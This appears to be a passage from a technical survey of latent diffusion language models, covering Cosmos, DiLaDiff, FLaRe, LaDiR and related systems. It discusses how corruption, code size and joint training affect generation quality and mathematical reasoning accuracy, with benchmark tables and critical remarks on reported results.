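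Systems for ordinary prose have the same problem. Meshchaninov and colleagues found that the autoencoder in Cosmos could compress 512 tokens of Wikipedia into 16 vectors and recover every token. But when they trained an autoencoder only to reconstruct text (128 tokens in 16 vectors) and generated stories from its latent space, the stories scored 0.294 on MAUVE. Adding other training techniques raised the score to 0.836 without changing the size of the code.

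*DiLaDiff* (Lemercier, Geffner and colleagues, 2026) combines a latent code with a masked diffusion model, which uses the code as it fills in the blanks. The paper compares text decoded from codes that the encoder made from real web text with text decoded from codes that the denoiser generated. In one setting with as many vectors as tokens, the encoder's codes gave a MAUVE of 0.90 and the generated codes 0.14. Both used the same decoder, so the drop comes from the generated codes or from the decoder's inability to cope with their errors.

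Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model*, give a formula that separates these quantities. Their system, Cola DLM, is a variational autoencoder whose codes come from a learned denoiser. Averaged over all texts, its training objective (a lower bound on the log-probability of the text) equals

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(w \mid z_0)\big] \;-\; I(W; Z_0) \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\bar q(z_0)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{gen}}(z_0)\big).$$

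The first term measures reconstruction. The second, $I(W; Z_0)$, is the amount of information the code carries about the text. The third is zero when $\bar q$, the distribution of the encoder's codes over all texts, matches $p_{\mathrm{gen}}$, the distribution of codes the denoiser generates. A more detailed code improves the first term but worsens the second, and it usually makes the third harder to keep small.

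The formula alone doesn't settle how much of the text the code should determine, which matters to anyone who reads decoded text. Suppose both networks were perfect and the texts had entropy $H$. If the code stored the entire text, the first term would be 0 and the second would subtract $H$. If the code stored nothing and the decoder wrote realistic text unaided, the first term would be $-H$ and the second would subtract nothing. The total is $-H$ either way. In a real system, how much the code determines depends on which network models its share of the information better and on whatever else the designers do to shape the code.

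### How corruption turns a point into a region

FLaRe, LaDiR, Cosmos and DiLaDiff shape the code in much the same way, by corrupting something during training and still requiring the original text as output. FLaRe applies three kinds of corruption.

Token substitution replaces each token in the encoder's input chain with a random one with probability 0.3, while the decoder's target remains the clean chain. A typical chain has 21 tokens, so about six change, and fewer than one chain in a thousand is left unchanged. Ann's chain might become 9 × 2 = 18 and 18 + 7 = 21. The 7 is wrong, but the 18 and the 21 still imply a 3. The encoder has to give this damaged chain and thousands of other damaged versions codes that decode to the same clean chain, so their codes end up close together. The code must also represent how the numbers fit together, since copying the tokens would preserve the errors.

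Added noise acts on the code itself. For half of the codes, training replaces $z$ with

$$\tilde z = \delta z + \sqrt{1 - \delta^2}\,\xi, \qquad \delta = 0.7,$$

where $\xi$ is Gaussian noise. If the numbers in the code have unit variance, this is about as noisy as the straight path from code to noise at $s = 0.5$. To see what the noise does, take two equally common chains whose codes are a distance $D$ apart. The best possible decoder chooses the nearer one, and it chooses wrongly with probability

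$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\delta D}{2\sqrt{1 - \delta^2}}\right) \approx \Phi(-0.49\,D),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. At $D = 1$ that is 31%, and at $D = 6$ it is 0.2%. Without noise, any distance above zero would do. With noise, the encoder has to leave real room between 9 × 2 = 18 and 8 × 2 = 16, and the decoder has to return the same chain from anywhere in that room. At $D = 6$, a generated code can miss by almost 3 in the direction of the wrong chain and still decode correctly. This separation is cheap in a large code, since a difference of 0.09 in each of FLaRe's 4,096 numbers is enough for a distance of 6. (With many rival chains the distances must be somewhat larger.)

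Latent dropout sets parts of the code to zero, with probability 0.4 in FLaRe. If the 18 depended on only a few numbers, dropout would often erase it. Training therefore favours codes that spread each piece of content over many numbers, so a local error in a generated code does less harm.

According to Ouali and colleagues, without corruption, a thought that lands near the right code tends to keep the plan but may decode to different values. For example, the decoder might write 9 × 2 = 16 for Ann's brother. Ouali and colleagues tested the corruptions by leaving out one at a time.

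| Corruption in training | Reconstruction | Direct | Decoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 43.8% | 49.4% |
| All except token substitution | 99.6% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| All except added noise | 94.2% | 44.5% | 50.8% |
| All except dropout | 96.1% | 44.8% | 51.0% |
| All three | 96.8% | 47.1% | 53.2% |

The combination performs best on both readings, though it reconstructs three points worse than the autoencoder without corruption. The ranking of the individual corruptions is less certain. With 1,319 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error of a single score is about 1.4 points, so much of a two-point gap could be chance. Oddly, noise and dropout without token substitution gave a lower decoded accuracy (47.6%) than no corruption (49.4%). That may also be chance, or widening the regions may help little unless the encoder also learns which chains belong together.

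Kang and colleagues report much larger effects from corruption in LaDiR. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 68.3% without noise on the codes, 70.2% without token substitution and 84.2% with both. This may be because LaDiR generates its reasoning as a series of codes, one per step, so an imperfect code becomes part of the input for the next. But the two systems use different base models and different kinds of text, so their results support using corruption without giving a single estimate of its benefit.

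The Cosmos encoder compresses the hidden states of a frozen BERT model rather than raw tokens. Training corrupts these states, either by setting 30% of the vectors to zero (masking) or by adding noise. It also penalises the squared difference between the rebuilt and clean hidden states, and applies dropout to the code, setting 40% of its numbers to zero. As Meshchaninov and colleagues added these measures one after another, MAUVE rose from 0.294 to 0.464 with the squared-error penalty, to 0.586 with masking, to 0.767 with noise and to 0.836 with dropout. Each measure had an optimum; raising dropout from 40% to 50%, for example, lowered MAUVE to 0.724.

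They also tested smoothness directly. They mixed the codes of two random texts in varying proportions, added diffusion noise, used the denoiser to estimate the clean code, and decoded the result. Midway between two texts, perplexity rose much faster for the autoencoder trained only on reconstruction. In another test, they added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the codes of real texts, and the full version of the decoder still recovered the texts almost perfectly.

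DiLaDiff also needed heavy corruption. In the table below, "recovered" is the share of tokens that the decoder gets right when it is given the code and a partly masked text. The baseline is 45.2%, which the masked diffusion model recovers without any code.

| Training of the autoencoder | Recovered | MAUVE of generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Strong corruption (the chosen setting) | 69.4% | 0.82 |
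| Medium corruption | 75.2% | 0.71 |
| Weak corruption | 81.1% | 0.24 |
| Strong, but with fewer codes replaced by pure noise | 92.2% | 0.21 |

In the last row, Lemercier and colleagues replaced the entire code with random noise 50% of the time during training, down from 75%. The decoder then relied far more on the code, and generation collapsed. They describe DiLaDiff's weak setting as the one from Cosmos. The masking rates match, but going by the formulas in the two papers, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.3 in the weak setting, compared with 0.71 in Cosmos. The table is therefore good evidence that weak corruption fails on long web texts, but not that the Cosmos recipe fails in DiLaDiff.

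A larger encoder raised recovery to 76.7%, more than medium corruption did, while MAUVE fell only to 0.78. Better reconstruction lowers MAUVE most when it comes from removing the corruption that made the latent space smooth.

### What the code has to carry

Leaving words out of the text before encoding it also makes denoising easier. Ann's chain in prose might read "Her brother is twice as old, so he is 9 × 2 = 18. In three years he will be 18 + 3 = 21." The symbolic version keeps only the two equations. Ouali and colleagues trained autoencoders on both kinds of chain. With eight slots, the autoencoders reconstructed 98.5% of symbolic chains exactly, compared with 43.8% of prose chains.

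Exact matching exaggerates the difference because a longer text has more chances to contain an error. If prose chains had 50 tokens and errors were independent, an exact-match rate of 43.8% would mean that about 1.6% of tokens were wrong. The same calculation for 21-token symbolic chains gives 0.07%. The gap is still large, and it also appears in answer accuracy. The model with prose codes reached 40.9% direct and 44.7% decoded accuracy, while the best symbolic version reached 50.7% and 61.3%.

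That best version has a decoder with two routes. One generates the symbolic chain from the code alone. The other generates the prose chain from the code and the question, which supplies the names and units that the symbols lack. Training on both routes beat training on the symbolic route alone, which gave 48.6% direct and 55.6% decoded accuracy. Training on the prose route alone gave 46.3% direct and 59.8% decoded accuracy. The 59.8% may be inflated, because the prose decoder is given the question and may work out part of the answer from it rather than from the code. This doesn't affect the 61.3%, since FLaRe's standard decoded reading uses the symbolic route without the question.

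The choice of decoder also affects the code. When Ouali and colleagues replaced a fine-tuned decoder of 1 billion parameters with one of 3 billion, decoded accuracy rose from 46.7% to 53.2% and direct accuracy rose from 40.8% to 47.1%. The direct answer never passes through the decoder, so the larger decoder must have changed what the encoder stored. Ouali and colleagues suggest that a strong decoder lets the encoder omit details that the decoder can restore, which gives the denoiser an easier target. If they are right, part of the gain comes from moving content out of the code and into the decoder, and the decoded text includes details that were never in the code.

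### How much to compress

FLaRe's results favour a small code, but the results for prose are mixed. For 128-token texts, Cosmos's MAUVE score rose from 0.403 with 8 vectors to 0.836 with 16, 0.901 with 32 and 0.940 with 128. The uncompressed BERT states scored 0.762, lower than Cosmos with 16 vectors, which is an eight-fold reduction in length. Meshchaninov and colleagues still recommend compressing only about four-fold, and they found that 16 vectors failed to give plausible text for long inputs.

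The best code size for DiLaDiff depended on the amount of corruption. With medium corruption, 16-fold compression gave the best MAUVE score, 0.80, and no compression gave the 0.14 mentioned above. With strong corruption, the uncompressed code scored 0.77 and two-fold compression scored 0.82. Lemercier and colleagues conclude that a larger code needs stronger regularisation, in the form of more corruption.

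Ouali and colleagues found that larger codes also require more of the denoiser's training to be near pure noise. Suppose a code repeats the same value in four places. Averaging the four copies cuts the noise in half, so the value stays readable at a noise level that would hide a single copy. Signal and noise are equally strong at $s = 0.5$ for one copy, but only at $s \approx 0.67$ for the average of four. FLaRe's collapse at 32 slots may therefore be partly due to using settings that suited eight slots, and a retuned system might degrade less.

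The measures also differ. Changing a dog to a cat in a story does not lower the MAUVE score, whereas a single wrong digit on GSM8K makes the answer incorrect. For stories, extra capacity mostly helps the prose sound natural.

No fixed number of slots suits every chain. Ouali and colleagues describe a variant that encodes chains of up to 16 tokens in 8 slots, chains of up to 24 tokens in 12, and longer ones in 16. The denoiser still refines all the slots together, so the number of sequential steps stays the same.

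### Fitting the space to the denoiser

All of this corruption is indirect, because the designers guess which properties will help a denoiser, then train an autoencoder to have them and freeze it before testing the guess. In *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model*, Meshchaninov, Shabalin and colleagues (2026) instead train the autoencoder and denoiser together. Their system, LDLM, uses a trainable encoder to turn the hidden states of a frozen GPT-2 into codes. A denoiser learns to generate these codes, and its loss also adjusts the encoder.

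Training an encoder on both the denoising and reconstruction losses is difficult because they conflict. The denoising loss is smallest when all codes shrink towards zero, because there is then nothing left to predict. The reconstruction loss is lower when codes are large and the decoder can easily tell them apart. When both losses acted on the encoder from the start, the denoising loss dominated and MAUVE was 0.4 on a scale of 0 to 100. Phasing in the denoising loss over 50,000 steps raised MAUVE to 67.0. In a separate comparison with a shorter phase-in, choosing noise levels adaptively, so that training concentrates where the loss changes fastest, raised it from 11.8 to 81.7.

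LDLM also adds noise to the code before decoding, and the amount strongly affects the generated text. MAUVE was 3.3, 81.7 and 89.1 at standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 3, then fell to 0.4 at 4. Perplexity was best at 4 (38.1, compared with 66.3 at the chosen setting of 3) because the model had collapsed into repetitive, easily predicted text, so perplexity alone is not a reliable way to judge the latent space.

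The reconstruction loss was just as important. LDLM trains its encoder on the squared error in reconstructing GPT-2's hidden states, and a separate network learns to turn those states into tokens without influencing the encoder. Replacing the squared error with the usual token loss lowered MAUVE from 81.7 to 15.1. Meshchaninov and colleagues explain that, under noise, the token loss forces every pair of codes apart, however similar the texts. Squared error lets similar texts have nearby codes, because the decoder can return an average of their hidden states with little error.

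That leniency is an advantage for web text but could be a serious fault for arithmetic. The hidden states of "16" and "18" may well be close together when the rest of the sentence is the same, and a decoder that outputs their average loses which number was meant. FLaRe gets its smoothness from corruption and keeps the token loss, which at least directly penalises confusing the two numbers.

To isolate the benefit of joint training, Meshchaninov and colleagues first trained the same autoencoder with the same decoder noise, then froze its encoder and trained the denoiser. This scored 34.0 on MAUVE, compared with 89.1 for joint training. A latent space built in the style of Cosmos scored 53.4, and GPT-2's unmodified hidden states scored 36.6. The first author of LDLM is also the first author of Cosmos, so there is little reason to suspect that the Cosmos-style baseline was built carelessly.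 These tests used 128-token pieces of web text.

Cola DLM first trains its autoencoder with a reconstruction loss, a KL term and a BERT-style masking task, which Guo and colleagues include so that the encoder keeps learning meaning while the decoder learns surface wording. It then trains the autoencoder and the denoiser together, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the encoder. The code is as long as the text, and the denoiser generates it in blocks from left to right, refining the positions within a block together. Unlike the decoders of LD4LG and PLANNER, the decoder also has access to the code of the prompt, so differences between two outputs may not come entirely from the generated code. Guo and colleagues compared Cola DLM with an ordinary language model and a masked diffusion model on eight benchmarks. Each model had about 2 billion parameters and used up to about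 2,000 exaFLOPs of training compute ($2 \times 10^{21}$ operations). They report that Cola DLM scales well, and that better likelihood often doesn't correspond to better generation quality.

Liang, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue in *AURORA-LM* that compressing and smoothing the code makes diffusion easier but sacrifices exact wording. They instead train a wide code purely for reconstruction, freeze it, and adapt the denoiser to it. A narrow layer compresses the noisy input, but the denoiser still predicts the clean code at full width. Training also puts more weight on high noise levels as the code gets wider, in line with the averaging argument above. They report the best results among the diffusion systems they compared on web text and XSum summaries, and a 1-billion-parameter version beat a larger public latent-diffusion model on nine benchmarks.

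AURORA-LM freezes its encoder and LDLM finds freezing harmful, but both results fit the view that the code and the denoiser have to match, whichever one is adapted to the other. AURORA-LM redesigns the denoiser to suit the latent space, which LDLM's frozen version does not do. AURORA-LM's approach is attractive for someone who wants to read the code, because a code that fixes the exact words leaves less for the decoder to fill in. It is unclear whether the approach would work for reasoning, given how badly FLaRe did with its most precise codes.

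### One code, several texts

DiLaDiff's decoder makes random choices as it fills in tokens, so one code can decode to several texts. Lemercier and colleagues decoded the same code ten times with different random seeds. Using BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning, they compared the ten texts with each other and with texts decoded from a second code with the same seeds. Texts from one code were clearly more alike than texts from different codes, but they still varied. The code therefore determines roughly what the text is about but leaves some of the content or wording to the decoder.

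Another test added increasing amounts of noise to a code while keeping the decoder's random choices fixed. The decoded text drifted gradually from the original meaning, and some changes only replaced a word with a synonym. Local smoothness should look like this in prose. In a calculation, the same gradual drift would produce wrong steps, because numbers have no synonyms.

FLaRe's decoder always picks the most probable next token, so it writes the same chain every time it decodes the same thought. But the thought may still allow other chains. If the decoder gives 18 a probability of 0.55 and 16 a probability of 0.45, the reader sees only 18.

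Cosmos offers a way to measure how well a text represents the code it came from. Meshchaninov and colleagues decoded generated codes, encoded the resulting texts, and compared the new codes with the originals. If the text captured everything in the code, the two would be equal. The mean squared difference was 0.721 for the autoencoder trained only on reconstruction and 0.499 with all the smoothing measures, so even with smoothing, a generated code differs noticeably from the code of its own text. Some of that difference is surely error that the decoder correctly discards. In a reasoning system, though, the answer reader uses the generated code itself, including whatever the decoder discards.

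## Denoising one reasoning step at a time: LaDiR

LaDiR gives each sentence in a chain of reasoning its own code and generates the codes in order, whereas FLaRe, which came later, packs the whole chain into one code. Kang and colleagues presented LaDiR at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. In their mathematics experiments, the model answers from the codes without turning them into text, and the decoder only lets people see what the codes contain. In their experiments with the number game Countdown, the decoder's text is the answer.

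### From sentences to blocks

LaDiR learns from questions with written solutions. Its data preparation cuts each solution at the words "The answer is" into the chain before them and the answer after them, then splits the chain into sentences. Ann's chain in prose has two sentences, "Her brother is twice as old, so he is 9 × 2 = 18" and "In three years he will be 18 + 3 = 21."

The encoder, which works much like FLaRe's, compresses each sentence separately into a small latent code, or block. The decoder, an existing language model with fixed weights, turns one block at a time back into a sentence.

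A block has four slots of 512 numbers and represents 22 text tokens on average, or about 93 numbers per token, half as many as in FLaRe. (Kang and colleagues give four slots in their list of settings and in two of their analyses, but six in one passage of the appendix. In a separate test of block sizes, reconstruction became nearly perfect at six.) Ann's solution takes two blocks, or eight slots, the same size as a FLaRe code, while a seven-sentence solution takes 28 slots. The number of slots depends only on the number of sentences, so a sentence that only introduces an unknown $x$ gets the same four slots as one with two calculations.

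LaDiR was less accurate with longer blocks. It solved 84.2% of GSM8K problems with one sentence per block, 78.4% with two sentences in eight slots, and 72.0% with three sentences in twelve. On MATH, a set of high-school and competition problems, accuracy fell from 45.2% to 36.1%. Kang and colleagues attribute the drop to larger blocks being harder to denoise.

*LaDi-RL* (2026), a follow-up that adds reinforcement learning, nevertheless puts the whole chain into a single block of, for example, 64 vectors. The stated reasons are that one large enough block can reconstruct short chains, typically under 1,000 tokens, and that using one block makes the model simpler. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because a code that allows good reconstruction can still be hard for a denoiser to generate, as FLaRe's 32-slot version showed.

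### Generating a solution

After the encoding, a single language model, LLaMA 3.1 8B in the mathematics experiments, serves as both the denoiser and the answer reader, and determines when to stop reasoning. For Ann's problem, its input starts as the question, a marker that opens a block, an embedding of the noise level, and four slots of random numbers, in that order. The model denoises all four slots together until $s = 0$, and a second marker then closes the block.

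At each closing marker, a small classifier on top of the model chooses between another block and the answer. If it chooses another block, the finished one stays in the input and the model denoises the next in the same way. Once it chooses the answer, the model writes the answer token by token, with access to the question and all the blocks. Leaving out the stopping decisions, the probability of $B$ blocks followed by the answer $a$ is

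$$p(z^{(1)}, \dots, z^{(B)}, a \mid Q) = \left[\prod_{b=1}^{B} p\big(z^{(b)} \mid Q, z^{(<b)}\big)\right] p\big(a \mid Q, z^{(1)}, \dots, z^{(B)}\big).$$

This has the same form as the probability of an explicit chain and its answer, with blocks in place of tokens.

Within a block, each slot can attend to every other slot, so a change in one can affect the rest at the next step. A block can also attend to earlier blocks, but not to later ones. If the first block for Ann's problem ends up containing 9 × 2 = 16, the second block can build on the 16 or perhaps compensate for it, but no later step can change the first block. Kang and colleagues motivate LaDiR by pointing out that ordinary language models cannot revise tokens they have already written. LaDiR removes that restriction only within a sentence.

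Training combines three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = 5\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FM}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{answer}} + 2\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{stop}}.$$

The first term is the flow-matching loss on the blocks. The second is large when the model gives the correct answer tokens a low probability, and the third is large when it gives the correct stopping decision a low probability. In the first training stage, the earlier blocks in the input all come from the encoder and are therefore correct. At inference, the model has only the blocks it generated itself, and their errors accumulate. A second training stage, described in the next section, prepares the model for these errors.

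### Pushing samples apart

Different starting noise can still lead to the same solution, which is wasteful when someone draws many samples hoping that one is right. To make the samples more varied, LaDiR starts from noise at twice the scale used in training and generates many thoughts for a question in parallel while pushing similar ones apart.

Let $z_i$ be a vector in one sample, $z_j$ another vector in the same batch, and $d_{ij}$ the distance between them. At each denoising step, the sampler computes

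$$F(z_i) = \sum_{j \ne i} 2\left(1 - \frac{d_{ij}^2}{\sigma^2}\right) e^{-d_{ij}^2/\sigma^2}\,(z_i - z_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the median distance over all pairs at that step. It then adds $\gamma_{\max}\, s\, F(z_i)$ to the denoiser's result, with $\gamma_{\max} = 0.8$. The push is strongest at the start and fades to nothing as $s$ approaches 0.

The direction $z_i - z_j$ points away from $z_j$. The factor in front of it is about 1.17 for a pair at half the median distance, zero at the median, and about −0.26 at one and a half times the median. As printed, the formula therefore repels vectors that are closer than the median distance and weakly attracts those that are farther apart, although Kang and colleagues describe it only as repulsion.

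LaDiR tested the noise scale and repulsion on Countdown by counting the different solutions among 100 samples. Doubling the noise scale from 1 to 2 raised both diversity and accuracy, while a scale of 3 increased diversity further but lowered accuracy. Diversity was lowest without repulsion, but setting $\gamma_{\max}$ to 1 or more reduced accuracy. Repulsion also makes each thought depend on the other samples in its batch, so regenerating a thought exactly requires the starting noise of every sample in the batch.

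### Where the output comes from

On mathematics problems, LaDiR produces its answer without using the decoder. Kang and colleagues designed it this way to save decoding time. Replacing the decoder with one that wrote nonsense would therefore leave every mathematics score unchanged. People can still read the decoder's text to inspect the thought.

One LaDiR example shows how text decoded from latent blocks can differ from an explicit chain of reasoning. Gretchen has 110 coins, with 30 more gold coins than silver, and the task is to find how many are gold. LaDiR generates seven blocks and correctly answers 70. The first block decodes to a sentence that defines $x$ as the number of silver coins. The second decodes to a garbled sentence, which says "the number of silver coins is $x + 30$ gold coins". The third gives the correct equation, $x + (x + 30) = 110$, and the rest solve it. In an explicit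 chain, the garbled sentence would be part of the input for every later step. Here, the later blocks and the answer depended on the second block's four vectors instead. The error may be in those vectors, or the decoder may have worded correct vectors badly.

For Countdown, Kang and colleagues switched off answer generation. They put the whole solution into a single block of four slots and scored the text that the decoder wrote from it. With a broken decoder, the score would be zero. The decoded text is the system's output, so there is no separate answer to compare it with.

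But the score then measures the denoiser and the decoder together. For example, with the numbers 97, 38, 3 and 17 and the target 14, one solution is 97 − 38 = 59, 59 − 17 = 42, 42 ÷ 3 = 14. Once the decoder has written "97 − 38 =", it can work out the 59 without the code, like the 18 in Ann's chain. It would be harder for the decoder to choose the numbers and operations itself, because it works from the block and doesn't see the puzzle. A correct solution is therefore good evidence that the code held the plan, but weaker evidence that it held the intermediate results.

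Kang and colleagues report only direct scores for mathematics and only decoded scores for Countdown. In FLaRe, direct and decoded scores for the same thoughts often differed by several points, so one can't substitute for the other. Countdown also doesn't test the step-by-step procedure or the stopping classifier, because each puzzle uses only one block.

### Mathematics and code

For the mathematics experiments, Kang and colleagues trained on DART-MATH, a set of 585,000 synthetic solutions based on GSM8K and MATH. They tested on those two benchmarks and five others, ranging from school exams to university-level theorems. Pass@1 is the share of problems solved in a single attempt. Pass@100 is the share for which at least one of 100 attempts is correct, so reaching that accuracy in practice would require a way to recognise a correct one.

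The table compares LaDiR with several alternatives. The explicit chains come from the same 8B model, fine-tuned to write out its reasoning. Temperature controls how randomly that model picks its tokens. TaH+, another latent method, does extra hidden computation only on tokens that a learned component marks as hard.

| Method | GSM8K, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@1 | Average of seven, Pass@1 | Average of seven, Pass@100 |
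|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLANNER | 18.7% | 5.7% | 13.6% | 20.3% |
| LD4LG | 32.9% | 9.1% | 15.7% | 21.7% |
| Coconut | 68.3% | 37.3% | 31.9% | 34.8% |
| Explicit chain, temperature 1.2 | 82.6% | 41.2% | 38.4% | 48.8% |
| Explicit chain, temperature 0.1 | 84.9% | 43.8% | 41.3% | 42.6% |
| TaH+ | 85.9% | 46.1% | 42.0% | 45.5% |
| LaDiR | 84.8% | 46.2% | 43.5% | 52.0% |

LaDiR's lead over explicit chains at the first attempt is small but fairly consistent. It scores 2.1 to 4.2 points higher on six of the seven benchmarks and ties on GSM8K. The largest difference is on a Chinese university entrance exam with only 30 questions, where 4.2 points is little more than one question. The average gives this exam the same weight as a benchmark with 2,800 questions, and without it the mean lead is about 2.2 points. The reported average for explicit chains also seems slightly off, since the seven printed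 scores average 41.0%, not 41.3%.

The Pass@100 results support LaDiR more strongly. Raising the temperature of the explicit chains from 0.1 to 1.2 solves more problems within 100 attempts but lowers single-attempt accuracy by three points. LaDiR does better on both measures. Kang and colleagues say that it has the highest Pass@100 on every benchmark, but their own scores don't fully support this. On olympiad problems it reached 15.3%, compared with 17.8% for a method that compresses reasoning into discrete codes, and on one other benchmark explicit chains were ahead by 0.4 points.

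LD4LG and PLANNER are weak baselines. Their averages are barely above the 12.2% of a model trained to answer without reasoning. Both were designed for ordinary prose, where a wrong number matters little. Their scores show that denoising an encoding of the text isn't enough for arithmetic.

For programming, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a different model, Qwen3-8B-Base, on 73,000 Python examples and tested it on four benchmarks of short programming tasks. LaDiR solved 74.5% of the tasks on average, compared with 69.3% for ordinary fine-tuning of the same model and 71.8% for TaH+. The gain over ordinary fine-tuning was largest on HumanEval+, which checks programs with extra tests (84.2% compared with 76.5%), and smallest on HumanEval, the version without them (87.4% compared with 84.6%). Ouro, a model of 2.6 billion parameters that reasons by running its layers repeatedly, averaged 74.0%.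 It scored well above LaDiR on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems (80.4% compared with 66.8%), but below it on HumanEval. Ouro also differs from LaDiR in its base model and training data, so the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is more informative about the method.

### Countdown

The Countdown experiments use 500,000 puzzles, with a tenth of the target numbers held out for testing. LLaDA is an 8B masked diffusion model, and MGDM is a small diffusion model built for this task. "Solutions" is the average number of different valid solutions in 100 samples per four-number puzzle.

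| Method | Four numbers, Pass@1 | Four numbers, Pass@100 | Solutions | Five numbers, Pass@1 | Five numbers, Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 8B, fine-tuned | 46.7% | 65.3% | 3.0 | 8.9% | 15.4% |
| LLaDA 8B, fine-tuned | 51.2% | 75.2% | 5.4 | 34.4% | 45.2% |
| MGDM | 91.5% | 95.2% | 3.2 | 46.6% | 70.4% |
| LaDiR | 76.6% | 96.4% | 7.3 | 38.5% | 75.2% |

(The slightly lower 73.5% in the background section presumably comes from a different run or setting.)

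Countdown suits diffusion. A left-to-right model has to commit to 97 − 38 before it has worked out whether 59, 17 and 3 can make 14. LaDiR denoises all three equations together in a single block, so the first can still change to fit the last.

The latent code's contribution to the gain is less clear. LLaDA also avoids a fixed left-to-right order, but has no latent code. With five numbers, it closes most of the gap between the ordinary model's 8.9% and LaDiR's 38.5%. With four numbers, it closes little of the gap, and LaDiR is far ahead of both. MGDM beats LaDiR at the first attempt in both versions. It solves only Countdown, so it can't replace a general language model, but its score shows that diffusion can do much better on the four-number game than LaDiR's 76.6%. LaDiR overtakes MGDM only with many samples, where the variety of its solutions helps.

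### Speed

Kang and colleagues timed the systems on MATH, using identical hardware and batches of eight problems. Explicit chains took 4.7 seconds per problem and scored 43.1%. With 10 denoising steps per block, LaDiR took 4.9 seconds and scored 42.9%. With 30 steps, it took 14.8 seconds and scored 44.9%.

The near-tie in speed is unsurprising given how many passes through the model each method needs. An explicit chain needs 22 passes for a 22-token sentence. LaDiR uses classifier-free guidance, which requires two predictions per step, so 10 steps take 20 passes if the model computes the two predictions one after the other.

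LaDiR needs more than 10 steps to reach its best accuracy, though. Across the seven mathematics benchmarks, going from 10 steps to 30 added 4.8 points on average, and going from 10 to 50 added 9.8. If the average of 43.5% comes from 50 steps, which seems to be the normal setting, then 10 steps would give about 34%, well below the 41.3% for explicit chains. At the rate measured on MATH, 50 steps would take about 25 seconds per problem, five times as long as writing out an explicit chain. LaDiR can apparently match the speed of explicit chains or exceed their average accuracy, but not with the same number of steps.

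The same timing comparison lists Pass@100 scores that conflict with the main results. On MATH, it gives 89.0% for explicit chains, and 90.7% and 92.8% for LaDiR with 10 and 30 denoising steps. The main results for MATH give at most 52.5% for explicit chains at any temperature and 63.7% for LaDiR. A different number of steps can't explain the gap, especially for explicit chains, which have no denoising steps. The higher figures are closer to the main results for GSM8K, where explicit chains reach up to 91.8% and LaDiR 93.7%, so somebody may have copied the wrong column. Kang and colleagues don't explain the mismatch, and the higher figures are best left out of comparisons.

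### A second implementation with much lower scores

Ouali and colleagues built their own version of LaDiR as a baseline for FLaRe and got a very different result on GSM8K. The last row of the table shows the original LaDiR result for comparison. Every score is a direct reading. "No reasoning" means a model trained to give only the answer.

| Model size | No reasoning | LaDiR | FLaRe, first training stage | Explicit chain |
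|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 27.3% | 39.3% | 50.0% | 59.7% |
| 1B | 35.0% | 40.6% | 55.3% | 62.5% |
| 3B | 39.2% | 41.5% | 62.5% | 72.4% |
| 8B (original LaDiR) | 16.4% | 84.8% | – | 84.9% |

In the original paper, LaDiR performs as well as explicit reasoning chains. In the reimplementation, it trails them by about 20 points with 0.5B and 1B models and by 31 points with a 3B model, where it barely does better than using no reasoning.

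These scores don't suggest that the smaller models alone explain the discrepancy. As the model grows from 0.5B to 3B, explicit chains gain almost 13 points and the reimplemented LaDiR gains two. If size alone were the explanation, the gap between the two methods would have to widen up to 3B and then vanish by 8B. That isn't impossible, since the 0.5B model also comes from a different family, Qwen.

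The training data differ a great deal. Kang and colleagues used prose solutions to a mixture of mathematics problems, while Ouali and colleagues used about 600,000 symbolic chains for questions in the style of GSM8K. One effect is that a 1B model trained on the GSM8K-style questions answers 35.0% correctly with no reasoning, more than twice the 16.4% of the 8B model trained on DART-MATH. When the question alone often suffices for a good guess, training does less to make the answer reader use the blocks. In the original, accuracy rises by 68 points with reasoning, from 16.4% to 84.8%, so the blocks, or at least the computation used to generate them, contribute heavily to the answers.

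The blocks also differ in content. Ouali and colleagues gave each symbolic step, about six tokens long, its own block of three slots. FLaRe did better with symbolic chains than with prose, so the notation alone is unlikely to be the problem. Notation may matter more in LaDiR, where each block becomes part of the input for the next and a block made up almost entirely of numbers has no surrounding words to limit the effect of an error.

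Part of the gap could come from the number of denoising steps, which is 20 per block in the reimplementation. Interpolating between the gains that Kang and colleagues report for 30 and 50 steps suggests that going from 50 steps to 20 would lose about seven points. That is a third of the 22-point gap at 1B, if their averages carry over to GSM8K and to smaller models. Ouali and colleagues also followed the original in sampling LaDiR's answers at a temperature of 0.7, which is a slight handicap on arithmetic, while FLaRe always picked the most probable token.

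In most other respects, the reimplementation follows the original closely, with the same loss weights, guidance strength, starting noise and second training stage. However, Ouali and colleagues ran long series of experiments to tune FLaRe and describe no such search for LaDiR, so a better-tuned version might score higher than 40.6% at 1B. Their comparison between LaDiR and FLaRe is more reliable than the one between the two versions of LaDiR, because they trained LaDiR and FLaRe from the same base models on the same training chains. FLaRe was also already 11 to 21 points ahead after its first stage.

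Ouali and colleagues also estimate that LaDiR is 5.5 times slower than explicit chains, whereas the timings on MATH show the two taking about equally long. The estimate uses a measured time of 22 milliseconds per guided step. GSM8K solutions average 3.3 reasoning steps, so 20 denoising steps for each take about 1.5 seconds, compared with 0.46 seconds for FLaRe, which denoises only once. The two findings are compatible because the blocks replace different amounts of text. About 20 passes replace a 22-token sentence in the MATH timings, while the GSM8K estimate has 40 passes replacing a symbolic step that an ordinary model writes in about six passes.

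## Training the answer to use the latent thought

In LaDiR's first training stage, the answer reader is trained only on clean codes. At inference it receives codes from the denoiser, which may be slightly off in every number. A reader that has learned to find Ann's 21 in an exact pattern can then give a wrong answer even when the thought decodes correctly.

The denoiser's squared error weights all the numbers in a code equally. But a small error in the direction that separates 18 from 16 makes the answer wrong, while an error of the same size in most other directions is harmless. If the answer loss is applied only to clean codes, it doesn't train the denoiser to avoid the errors that change the answer.

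### LaDiR's second stage

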